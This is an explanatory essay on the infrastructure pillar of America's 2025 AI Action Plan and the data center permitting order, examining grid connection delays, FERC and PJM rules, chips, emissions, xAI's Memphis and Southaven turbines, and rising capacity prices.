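# "Build, Baby, Build": the infrastructure argument of America's 2025 AI Action Plan

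## What does "Build, Baby, Build" argue, and what did the government order?

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. President Donald Trump had called for such a plan in an executive order that January. It has three pillars: AI innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the plan was written by Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser.

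The slogan comes from the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The introduction says that the country needs "vast AI infrastructure" and the energy to power it, and that the administration will continue to reject "radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape". The next sentence reads, "Simply put, we need to 'Build, Baby, Build!'" The wording echoes "Drill, baby, drill", an older Republican chant for more oil drilling.

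Pillar II, "Build American AI Infrastructure", gives the details. The plan is a list of nonbinding recommendations. But on the day it came out, Trump also signed Executive Order 14318, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" (the permitting order), which turned part of Pillar II into instructions to federal agencies.

### Why AI needs so much electricity

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialized chips in parallel for weeks or months, and the finished model uses more computation for every answer it gives. The capacity to do this computation is called compute. The chips sit in data centers, which are buildings with their own power supply, cooling and network links. Both the chips and the cooling use electricity around the clock.

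The industry sizes a data center by the power it draws. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, roughly what 800 American homes use on average. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The permitting order covers data centers above 100 MW, each drawing more than about 80,000 homes do. Some projects are far larger. The day before the plan came out, OpenAI and Oracle announced a deal for another 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity, more than double the power used in San Francisco (Plautz and Marshall, 2025, *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*).

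### The argument and its evidence

The White House did not set out its case as a formal argument, but the reasoning is easy to put in order:

1. The United States is in a race with China for leadership in AI, and the winner will set the world's standards and reap large economic and military benefits.
2. Leadership in AI depends on compute.
3. Compute depends on chips, on data centers to house them and on electricity to run them.
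4. American permitting rules make it "almost impossible" to build these things at the speed the race requires.
5. The government should therefore clear the way.

The White House asserts most of this with little evidence. To support its claim of a race, it compares the competition over AI to the space race in the introduction and states that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". It mentions "competitors" there without naming them. At the start of Pillar II, the White House contrasts the United States with China, which has been expanding its grid. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, read the whole policy as being about a race with China.

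The White House states most plainly that leadership depends on compute in Pillar III's discussion of export controls, where it calls advanced compute "essential to the AI era". Compute clearly depends on chips, buildings and power, and hardly anyone in the field would dispute that building the most capable models depends on compute. But in Pillar I, the White House says the bottleneck to AI's full potential is that large organizations, including hospitals, are slow to adopt existing tools. More data centers would not obviously fix that. The claim about compute is therefore stronger for the race to build the best models than for the economic benefits that are supposed to follow.

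The argument depends most on the claim about permitting, which has the least support in the text. The White House gives no figures for "the speed that is required", such as a target in gigawatts, a date or a typical delay. The footnotes to Pillar II cite executive orders, statutes and one Energy Department article about an AI tool for permit reviews. Pillar III opens with the statement that America "currently is the global leader on data center construction", yet American companies won that lead under the rules the White House calls nearly prohibitive. Both statements could be true if even the fastest builder in the world is too slow to meet future demand, but the White House does not calculate whether that is the case.

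There was some evidence that permitting was slow. Full federal environmental reviews took 4.5 years on average, and a quarter took more than six, according to figures from the White House's environmental council reported by TechInformed, a technology news site. Those are long waits for a power line or a pipeline, but the figures are less relevant to data centers themselves. The vast majority of data center projects are on private land, where developers need approval from state and local authorities rather than federal agencies, as Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) pointed out in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*. The conclusion also holds only if developers are waiting mainly for permits, rather than for turbines, transformers or a connection to the grid.

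### Has American energy capacity "stagnated since the 1970s"?

Pillar II opens with the claim that American energy capacity "has stagnated since the 1970s" while China has expanded its grid. Capacity is the most electricity that all power plants together could produce at one moment, and demand is the amount customers draw.

The capacity of American power plants roughly doubled rather than stagnated, rising from a little under 600 gigawatts in 1980 to nearly 1,200 in 2023, according to the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics office. Much of the recent growth is wind and solar, which run for fewer hours than the plants of the 1970s did, so the doubling somewhat overstates the growth in output.

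The word fits demand better, at least in recent years. Plautz and Marshall reported that Bank of America expected American electricity demand to grow 2.5 percent a year over the coming decade, almost five times the rate from 2014 to 2024. That implies demand grew about half a percent a year in the earlier period. When sales barely grow, utilities have little reason to add plants, whatever the permitting rules, so slow building in those years is weak evidence that red tape was the cause.

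### What Pillar II recommends

The law firm Davis Polk counts about 30 recommended actions in Pillar II, out of more than 100 in the whole plan. The permitting actions rely on a few legal tools.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. An agency may still approve a harmful project once it has studied the harm. The agency writes an environmental impact statement for the most serious cases and a shorter environmental assessment for lesser ones. It can skip both if the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that normally have no significant effect on the environment. The White House wants new exclusions for data centers, and wants agencies to adopt exclusions that other agencies already have.

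NEPA applies only where there is a federal action, such as a permit, a lease of federal land or a grant. A developer who builds on private land with private money and needs no federal permit therefore doesn't need an exclusion from NEPA review. James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Plautz and Marshall that the new exclusions could speed projects up but were no "silver bullet", because opponents could still go to court and a judge would interpret the law independently.

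FAST-41 takes its name from Title 41 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act of 2015. It gives a large project a single timetable for all the agencies involved, posted on a public website. It speeds up reviews by coordinating them, without waiving any. The White House recommends opening it to all eligible data centers and the energy projects that serve them.

Under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, a builder needs a permit to put dredged or fill material into protected waters, including many wetlands. The Army Corps of Engineers issues nationwide permits that approve whole categories of routine work in advance. The plan recommends exploring a nationwide permit for data centers that would cover a site as large as a modern data center needs and would not require builders to notify the Corps before construction starts. Without that notice, the Corps would lose its chance to review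 a particular site and object.

The White House also wants to open federal land to data centers and their power plants, loosen rules under the Clean Air Act and other environmental laws, and keep foreign adversaries' equipment out of the resulting infrastructure.

For the electric grid there are three steps:

- **Stabilize** the grid of today. Keep existing power plants from closing early, use backup generators at times of peak demand, and hold every region to national standards for sufficient generation.
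- **Optimize** what exists. Get more electricity through current lines with better equipment and software, and find ways for large users to cut their consumption when the grid is under strain.
- **Grow** the supply. Connect new "dispatchable" power as fast as possible, support advanced geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion, and change power markets so that they reward stability.

Dispatchable power is generation that an operator can turn on when needed, such as gas, coal, nuclear or geothermal. The plan does not mention wind or solar, which is odd for a plan about speed. Plautz and Marshall note that renewable plants are usually the quickest to build, and cite federal figures in which wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80 percent of new generation in 2024. The need for power on windless nights is a real argument for preferring dispatchable plants, but supply-chain backlogs meant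 a new gas plant would take at least five years, and advanced nuclear and geothermal were further off. On the day the plan came out, the Energy Department also canceled a conditional loan for the Grain Belt Express, a transmission line meant to carry renewable power from the Great Plains to eastern cities.

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidizes chip making in the United States. The White House recommends that the Commerce Department remove "all extraneous policy requirements" from factories with grants under the act and seek a strong return for taxpayers. The rest of Pillar II covers secure data centers for military and intelligence work, training for electricians and other trades, and cybersecurity.

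Some of these measures are government interventions rather than cuts to regulation. Davis Polk saw the national standards for power supply as a break with the plan's deregulatory approach and a hint of closer federal scrutiny of state utilities. Keeping old plants open and redesigning power markets are also interventions.

### The permitting order

The order's official text, in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), has ten sections.

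| Section | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Policy: ease federal burdens on AI data centers and the infrastructure that powers them, and use federal land for them |
| 2 | Definitions of the projects that qualify |
| 3 | The Commerce Secretary starts a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| 4 | Revocation of Executive Order 14141, signed by President Joe Biden |
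| 5 | Agencies report useful categorical exclusions within 10 days and work on new ones; a presumption keeps some federal aid outside NEPA |
| 6 | The head of the FAST-41 council may list qualifying projects on the public website, and moves eligible ones into the full program |
| 7 | The Environmental Protection Agency adjusts its rules to speed permits, and identifies polluted sites that developers could reuse |
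| 8 | Agencies consult on endangered species once for ten years of common construction work; the Army reviews within 180 days whether projects need their own nationwide water permit |
| 9 | The Interior and Energy departments offer sites on federal land, and the Defense Department leases land on military bases |
| 10 | Standard limits: the order operates within existing law and available funds, and creates no right to sue |

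Section 2 defines which projects benefit. A "Data Center Project" is a facility that requires more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. A "Covered Component Project" is either infrastructure that such a facility depends on, like a power line or a gas turbine, or a factory that makes the parts, including chips. A project of either type qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 MW of load, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it.

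A data center that needs 150 MW has enough load both to meet the definition and to qualify, so its cost makes no difference. A data center that needs 80 MW fails the definition and stays outside the order even if it costs $1 billion. The $500 million route therefore matters mainly for components. A transformer factory that draws 20 MW qualifies if its sponsor commits $600 million. If the sponsor commits $300 million, the factory would need a national security case or a secretary's designation to qualify.

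Section 5 contains the other rule that takes some arithmetic. Federal money can bring a private project under NEPA if it gives an agency substantial control over the project. Under the order, agencies presume that aid below 50 percent of total costs does not. Suppose a project costs $2 billion:

- With $900 million in federal aid, the share is 900 / 2,000 = 45 percent. The presumption applies, and the aid stays outside NEPA.
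- With $1.1 billion, the share is 55 percent. The presumption does not apply, and the agency has to examine how much control it really has. It may still find that it has too little to trigger a review.

The presumption applies only to the federal funding. A federal permit or a lease of federal land for the same project can require a NEPA review on its own. Even so, $900 million is a lot of public money to spend without a NEPA review.

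Section 4 of Trump's order revoked one that Biden had signed on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. Biden also wanted AI data centers built quickly on federal land, but his order required developers who took the sites to bring enough new clean power to match their demand and to meet labor standards. Trump kept the offer of land, added financial support and dropped those conditions. By July 2025, both parties had accepted that the government should help build AI infrastructure, but they disagreed about what it could ask of developers in return.

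### Who welcomed the plan

Most of the praise came from companies that would build data centers or sell to them. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, welcomed the removal of barriers to faster construction. The day after the release, the White House published a long list of endorsements, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*. Chevron's chief executive, Mike Wirth, liked the faster permits and the demand for reliable energy. The National Mining Association took the protection of existing power plants as recognition that coal is essential. Meta, which was investing hundreds of billions of dollars in American infrastructure, approved of the regulatory climate, and the memory-chip maker Micron welcomed the attention to domestic chip factories. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noted that many of the recommendations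 matched its own earlier advice, and asked for attention to catastrophic risks and for strong export controls. Because the White House chose these statements, they are a poor guide to how the country received the plan, though they give a fair idea of who expected to gain from it.

Outside the industry, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, also supported the NEPA exclusions, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the plan favorably in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. Free-market economists were less sure. Wayne Crews, a fellow at the libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute, praised the attack on red tape but warned that the federal government might end up steering where data centers go and who pays for them. His concern is reasonable, since the permitting order offers both land and subsidies.

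### Later measures

In April 2026 Trump issued determinations under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president support industries that national defense depends on. On August 26, 2026 he declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the bulk-power system, the high-voltage part of the grid, and gave the Energy Department power to block purchases of it. Phillips, Connors and colleagues (2026) warn in *Executive Order Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System* that this could delay data centers that have to change suppliers.

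Congress made the largest change to the permitting rules. Paige Lambermont, another CEI fellow, had argued when the plan appeared that executive power was limited and that real reform of NEPA needed legislation. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), opponents of a project now have 150 days to challenge its environmental review, down from six years, and only those who commented during the review can sue. A court that finds a flaw can send the review back for correction but can no longer cancel the approval. Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

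The law also affects the 2025 order's 50 percent presumption. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo on the bill as it stood in October, Bookbinder (2026) wrote that the bill would narrow the range of federal actions that trigger NEPA, add categorical exclusions, and leave the rest of NEPA unenforceable.

Congress took a different approach to energy sources. *Trump to Sign Bill That Could Curb His Attacks* (Plumer and Halper, 2026) reports that the law eases permitting for both fossil fuel and renewable projects and sharply limits a president's power to revoke permits already granted. The article adds that Democrats sought this limit after Trump tried to stop offshore wind farms. The day before the signing, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in an interview that the law "will make it easier to build renewables" (Kimball, 2026, *Trump administration signals it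 will stop blocking renewable energy*).

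## Has building become faster, and was permitting the obstacle?

By late 2026, federal agencies had issued many orders, started many programs and selected many sites under the plan, but they could not credit it with a finished data center. The fullest count is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), for which the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public records as of August 27, 2026.

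| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The count measures paperwork more than construction. An agency can complete an "administrative output" by publishing guidance or setting up a program, even if nobody builds anything as a result. But the 33 unverifiable recommendations may include work that agencies have done without announcing it.

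For Pillar II, the Center found no completed data centers, delivered megawatts or measurable cuts in permitting or connection times that it could attribute to the plan. This finding is more convincing because the Center is broadly sympathetic to the plan. The Energy Department has announced about $1.9 billion for grid upgrades such as reconductoring (replacing the wires on existing lines with ones that carry more power), but the Center found no evidence yet that utilities had delivered new capacity.

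The biggest addition since August is the permitting law that Trump signed on December 3, which is too new to have sped anything up.

### The first federal projects

More than eight months after Trump signed the permitting order, the federal Permitting Council (2026) announced the first data center to enter FAST-41. The project expands a campus near Richmond, Virginia, where the developer QTS already ran four data center buildings. QTS needs authorization from the Army Corps of Engineers. The government posted the project on its public Permitting Dashboard on April 1, 2026. The project's page, *QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5 (RIC5)* (2026), showed four federal reviews, none of them complete, and an estimated finish of June 11, 2027. QTS expects to start construction by January 2028.

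That makes about 14 months of federal review, followed by up to seven more before work begins. It is too early to say whether FAST-41 helped, because the finish date is only a target and the Council did not estimate how long the reviews would have taken without the program.

The PORTS Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio, followed with FAST-41 coverage on June 16, 2026. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes a 10-gigawatt complex powered partly by new gas plants. SB Energy is developing it on a decommissioned Energy Department site and adjacent private land. Federal permitting matters more for a project like this than for most data centers because part of it is on federal land.

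The Energy Department had begun looking for such land before the plan existed. It named 16 of its sites as candidates in April 2025, and after the plan came out it chose four for the first round: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration has picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center with its own power supply. The Wilson Center noted that, as of late August, Amentum had no final lease and still faced permitting, safety and security reviews.

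### How many data centers need a federal permit?

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a report written for Congress, confirms that siting is mostly a state and local matter. The Service gives no figure for the share that need federal approval, and points out that no single federal requirement applies to every project. A developer is most likely to need a federal agency in these cases:

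- The project affects protected waters, which brings in the Army Corps.
- It needs a new interstate gas pipeline, which requires approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the regulator of interstate power lines and wholesale power markets.
- It depends on a nuclear plant, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses.
- It uses federal land.

Developers may also need air and water permits under federal law, but state agencies often issue those under delegated authority.

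Most of these cases concern the power supply rather than the data center. Microsoft, for instance, has agreed to buy power from a reactor that its owner is restarting at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor needs a federal permit, but the data centers that use its electricity may not. The premise that permitting holds back AI therefore mainly concerns power plants, pipelines and transmission lines.

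### What developers wait for

Developers can put up a data center much faster than utilities can supply it with power. The building time in the table below comes from ACEEE, a nonprofit that promotes energy efficiency. The averages for individual cities and regions come from the property firm JLL, as reported by CoStar. The figures for crowded parts of the grid come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which published them in October 2026, and *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026) summarizes them.

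| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Develop the data center itself | 1 to 2 years |
| Federal reviews for QTS Richmond (target) | about 14 months |
| Connect to the grid in Atlanta or Chicago | about 5 years on average |
| Connect a data center of 50 MW or more in Northern Virginia | about 7 years on average |
| Connect where the grid is short of capacity | commonly 4 to 7 years, sometimes 10 |
| Build a new gas plant (2025 estimate) | at least 5 years |

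Developers can do several of these steps at once, so the longest one sets the opening date. Suppose a project needs 14 months of federal review followed by two years of construction, and also faces a seven-year wait for a grid connection that starts on the same day as the review. The building is ready after a little over three years and then stands idle for almost four. If Congress abolished the review, the building would be ready 14 months sooner but would open on the same date, because it would still have to wait for the grid connection.

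The plan's premise can still hold, because permitting is partly why the grid takes seven years. A utility often has to build or upgrade transmission lines before it can serve a large new customer, and long lines need many approvals. Liu and colleagues reported that experts expect the December law to speed up those lines. The law also gives the federal government more power to site and approve certain large lines, according to Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*. This is the strongest evidence for the plan's diagnosis, although it concerns the grid more than data centers.

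Other causes of the delay have little to do with federal permits.

*Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Texas utility Oncor had more than 180 gigawatts of large loads (customers big enough to affect the regional grid) waiting to connect. That is more than the 154-gigawatt peak demand of PJM, the largest regional grid operator, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Such a queue overstates likely demand, because developers may request power for the same project in several places and some projects will never open. Forecasters therefore discount the requests. If a developer asks for 1,000 MW, has a 50 percent chance of building, and would use 70 percent of what it asked for, the forecast is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 350 MW. Even after such discounts, PJM expects large loads to add 39 gigawatts by 2030, a quarter of its present peak.

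PJM's auction for 2027/2028, in which power plants commit to be available that year, came out 6.6 gigawatts short of what the region needs for reliability, according to an order by FERC (2026). New plants also have to wait to be connected to the grid. In June 2026 the clean-energy trade group Advanced Energy United saw significant progress in reforming the connection process but no evidence yet that grid operators were handling requests faster (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform*). In November FERC approved a faster study process for MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest. Without it, MISO had expected delays to groups of projects totaling about 125 gigawatts (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

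The five-year estimate for a gas plant reflects supply-chain backlogs for equipment, which a permit does not shorten. Kahrl and Frick list 41 possible ways to connect large customers sooner, including having utilities buy equipment in advance.

Data Center Watch, a monitor run by the firm 10a Labs, counted at least 106 data centers that were blocked or delayed amid community opposition in the first half of 2026, representing about $198 billion in planned investment. The count combines short delays with defeats, so it is a poor measure of the time lost. But it suggests that local approval is the harder one to get for many developers.

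People in the industry also describe several obstacles. Idaho National Laboratory brought together more than 100 developers, utilities, nuclear companies and others in October 2025. According to the laboratory's *Bridging the Gap for Powering Data Centers* (2026), participants identified barriers including connection procedures, the difficulty of delivering power to a given site, data centers' fluctuating demand, and environmental considerations.

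The Wilson Center defends the administration by attributing the lack of finished infrastructure to how difficult building in America has become in recent decades. That is fair on timing, since nobody could have planned, approved and built a large power plant in the 13 months between the plan and the audit. But the plan started from the claim that building was too difficult, and promised to fix this by removing federal red tape. If the longest waits come from utilities, manufacturers and local governments, that remedy addresses only part of the difficulty.

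The administration expects the December permitting law to speed up building. At the signing, Trump promised to build "at record levels at record pace", and the White House predicts $1.5 trillion in new energy investment (Portuondo 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). Three days before the signing, Allsup (2026) wrote in *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* that developers faced more fragmented rules than ever.

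### Who controls a connection to the grid?

The administration has also tried to shorten the wait for grid connections directly, but federal law limits what it can do. The Federal Power Act of 1935 gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, and leaves retail sales and local distribution to the states.

A large data center does not fall clearly under federal or state authority. It usually buys power as a retail customer, but it may connect directly to high-voltage lines that carry power between states. Supporters of federal control argue that such a connection affects interstate transmission, and that FERC already regulates how power plants connect to the same lines. Opponents reply that connecting a customer is part of retail service, which Congress left to the states. If FERC claims too much authority, a court could throw out its rules and leave developers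 with years of uncertainty.

The dispute has shaped each step since the plan appeared.

On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department asked FERC to consider new rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid, according to the law firm White & Case. The department used a provision that lets the Energy Secretary propose rules to FERC, an independent commission that decides for itself what to adopt.

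In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant. The order left states with sole authority over how utilities divide the resulting costs among retail customers, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026).

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued "show cause" orders to all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction. Each had 60 days to justify its existing rules for large loads or propose better ones. FERC wanted faster studies, protection against shifting costs to other customers, rules for sites that share a power plant, new services for flexible customers, and a way to study power plants together with the nearby loads they serve. It dealt with each operator separately rather than writing one national rule, but kept the rulemaking open for regions without such an operator.

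A flexible customer can connect to the grid before the upgrades needed to serve it fully are finished. The Southwest Power Pool, which operates the grid in a group of central states, lets a data center start early if it cuts its consumption when told to. The data center becomes an ordinary customer once the utility finishes the upgrades. A developer facing a seven-year wait might gain more from this arrangement than from any change to environmental review, if its computing work can tolerate interruptions.

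PJM, the country's largest grid operator, had proposed requiring large loads to bring their own new generating capacity or accept cuts to their power when PJM asked for them, RTO Insider reported. These were the customers the administration wanted to connect faster. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan. It concluded that the proposed cuts intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

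All six grid operators filed new proposals between November 13 and 19, 2026, according to the investor newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). PJM now wants to study new power plants and new large loads in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). ISO New England would open its new process on June 1, 2027, to customers of 50 MW or more. Applicants would pay a $50,000 fee and a $150,000 study deposit, and customers without guaranteed service would face power cuts when prices rose above $250 per megawatt-hour (Headwaters Wire, 2026, *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers*).

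Large power buyers dislike PJM's proposal. John Miller, of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026) that the combined queue would slow both new generation and new connections. The association's members have an interest in the outcome because they want quick access to power. A one-year study is also only part of the wait, since the lines and plants still have to be built afterward.

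### Chips and the comparison with China

A data center with power still needs chips, and for chips the government has relied more on ownership and tariffs than on permits. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the American chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The plan had asked for a better return to taxpayers from the CHIPS Act, and the shares could provide one. But the money came from grants already awarded to Intel, so the deal provided no new funding for factories.

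In January 2026 Trump put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips and exempted those meant for American data centers. The exemption makes sense only if those data centers still depend on imports. New factories will take years to change that. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. A similar factory started the day the plan came out would probably still be under construction.

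Memory chips are also scarce, and faster permits for data centers would increase demand for the chips well before new factories could make more.

China has the opposite problem, with plenty of electricity but too few good chips. Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less computation per unit of electricity.

That shortage weakens the White House's use of China's growing grid as a warning. If energy decided the race, China should be ahead. Electricity may well limit how many chips American companies can run, and if so, expanding the grid faster would extend their lead. But that lead rests on having better chips and more of them. American export controls, which Pillar III covers, affect that advantage more directly than permitting does.

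## What does the build-out cost the environment, bill payers and neighbors?

Much of the burden of a data center falls on people outside the site. The largest environmental harm from a data center comes from the power plants that supply it.

Two estimates of these emissions differ by almost a factor of two. Berkeley Lab calculated in 2024 that American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, and that generating it released about 61 million metric tons of greenhouse gases. Gianluca Guidi and colleagues matched 2,132 data centers to the power plants in their regions and got 105 million tons for the year to August 2024. Both estimates use similar figures for electricity use, so the gap comes mostly from different assumptions about emissions per unit of electricity. By either estimate, data centers caused roughly 1 to 2 percent of the country's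 energy emissions before the Action Plan. Berkeley Lab expected their electricity use to reach 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028, about two to three times the 2023 level.

Berkeley Lab also estimated that data centers directly used 66 billion liters of water in 2023, mainly for cooling. Power plants consumed about 800 billion more to generate their electricity. These national totals are a poor guide to water use in any one town. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that most data centers in the state used no more water than a large office building, but a few used far more.

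*The Unpaid Toll* (Han et al., 2024) applies a federal health model to projected emissions and estimates that the resulting air pollution could cause more than $20 billion a year in health costs by the end of the decade. That figure depends on both the model and a forecast of fast growth.

### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data center called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The local grid could not yet supply all the power it needed, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. Aerial photographs from the Southern Environmental Law Center showed 35 of them in spring 2025. xAI had no air permit for the turbines, which the county health department had treated as temporary equipment. In July 2025 the department issued a permit for 15.

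University of Tennessee researchers found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels around the data center had risen 79 percent since it opened, although average levels rose much less. The city's air samples in June 2025 showed no dangerous levels of pollution, but the sampling lasted only two days and did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Neither result shows how much of the pollution came from the turbines rather than from the area's older industry.

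xAI then used the same approach for a second data center, Colossus 2, and put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The civil rights group NAACP sued in April 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the group says that xAI installed turbines there between August and December 2025 without permits, and that by April there were at least 27, with a combined capacity of 495 MW. It estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a higher allegation, of more than 5,000 tons a year plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. These are the critics' figures, and no court has tested them yet.

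The legal dispute is over whether the turbines needed a permit. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. On October 30, 2026, federal judge Debra M. Brown refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI this, but ruled that the regulator's view did not bind the court and that the plant was not a "mobile source" under the federal rules.

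The federal government has taken xAI's side. Brown had already turned down a Justice Department attempt to end the case on October 19. Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the department can end the group's lawsuit.

The NAACP is seeking pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A year-long violation would cost at most about $45 million, a modest sum for a company that can open a multibillion-dollar data center years earlier by bringing its own turbines.

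### What a shorter review loses

A large new source of air pollution normally needs a permit before construction. During the permit review, the regulator estimates the emissions, sets limits and decides which controls the owner must install. In Southaven, these questions went to a judge after the turbines were running.

A NEPA review gives the public similar information about a federal decision while the agency can still change the project. Alys Campaigne of the Southern Environmental Law Center told Plautz and Marshall that communities across the South wanted more information about the infrastructure that AI needs, "not less". Excluding routine projects from review saves the most time and does the least harm. The risk is that a class of "data center-related actions" would cover both a small substation and a campus with its own gas plant.

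Supporters of faster permits reply that slow reviews protect the existing power system, which runs largely on fossil fuels. SunZia, a transmission line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to go from proposal to construction. A rule that delays every project hurts technologies that need new sites and long transmission lines more than it hurts a coal plant that already has both. This is a good argument for permitting reform, but it supports the Action Plan only if the government lets clean projects use the faster process.

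For most of the period since July 2025 it did the reverse. Trump's tax law of that month cut the credits for wind and solar. Plautz and Marshall reported that the research firm BloombergNEF forecast the cuts would reduce the wind, solar and storage added through 2030 by 23 percent, or about 117 gigawatts. The Interior Department also added requirements for wind and solar projects on federal land. The lost capacity would not all have run at once, and batteries only store power, but few other plants could have opened as soon. Harry Godfrey of Advanced Energy United accused the administration of "creating scarcity" while talking about abundance. The limits on presidential power in the December 2026 permitting law may ease this problem.

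### Emergency orders for old power plants

The administration has also kept old plants running. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a plant to operate during an emergency. In May 2025 the Energy Department used it to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant open, days before Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to close it. The department has issued similar orders for other plants, including the Eddystone gas and oil units in Pennsylvania, and renewed them every 90 days.

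Consumers Energy said that keeping Campbell open for a little over four months, to the end of September 2025, had a net cost of $80 million. FERC allowed it to recover such costs from customers across much of the Midwest. The consultancy Grid Strategies estimated in a 2025 study for environmental groups that keeping open every large fossil fuel plant due to retire by the end of 2028 would cost $3 billion to $6 billion a year.

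On September 11, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 3-0 against the first Campbell order (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The judges warned that the Department of Energy's broad reading of "emergency" would encourage repeated intervention without a legal basis and could destabilize the energy market (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The court vacated only that order, and other disputes about the plant continue (Jones, 2026, *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits DOE Emergency Power*). But later orders will be hard to defend if they depend on the same reading.

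The department has a reasonable practical case. Several regions are short of generating capacity, and an old coal plant is available now, while a new gas plant takes years to build. But a shortage that planners can see years ahead is not an emergency, and state regulators and grid operators are already responsible for handling it.

### How data centers raise other people's bills

In the PJM region, much of the effect on bills comes through the capacity auction. PJM forecasts the highest demand for a future year and adds a reserve. Power plants then offer to be available that year, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. The last offer it accepts sets the price for all of them.

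Suppose existing customers need 1,000 MW and the price is $50 per megawatt-day, so they pay $50,000 a day. A new data center adds 50 MW, and to cover it PJM has to accept a $100 offer from another plant. The data center pays $5,000 a day for its own capacity. But the existing customers now pay the $100 price too, which doubles their bill to $100,000 a day although they use no more electricity. Most of the extra money goes to plants that were already running.

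Prices in PJM have risen much more than that. The figures below come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator.

| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day | Multiple of 2024/2025 price |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | 1 |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | 9.3 |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 (capped) | 11.4 |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 (capped) | 11.5 |
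| 2028/2029 | $325.00 (capped) | 11.2 |

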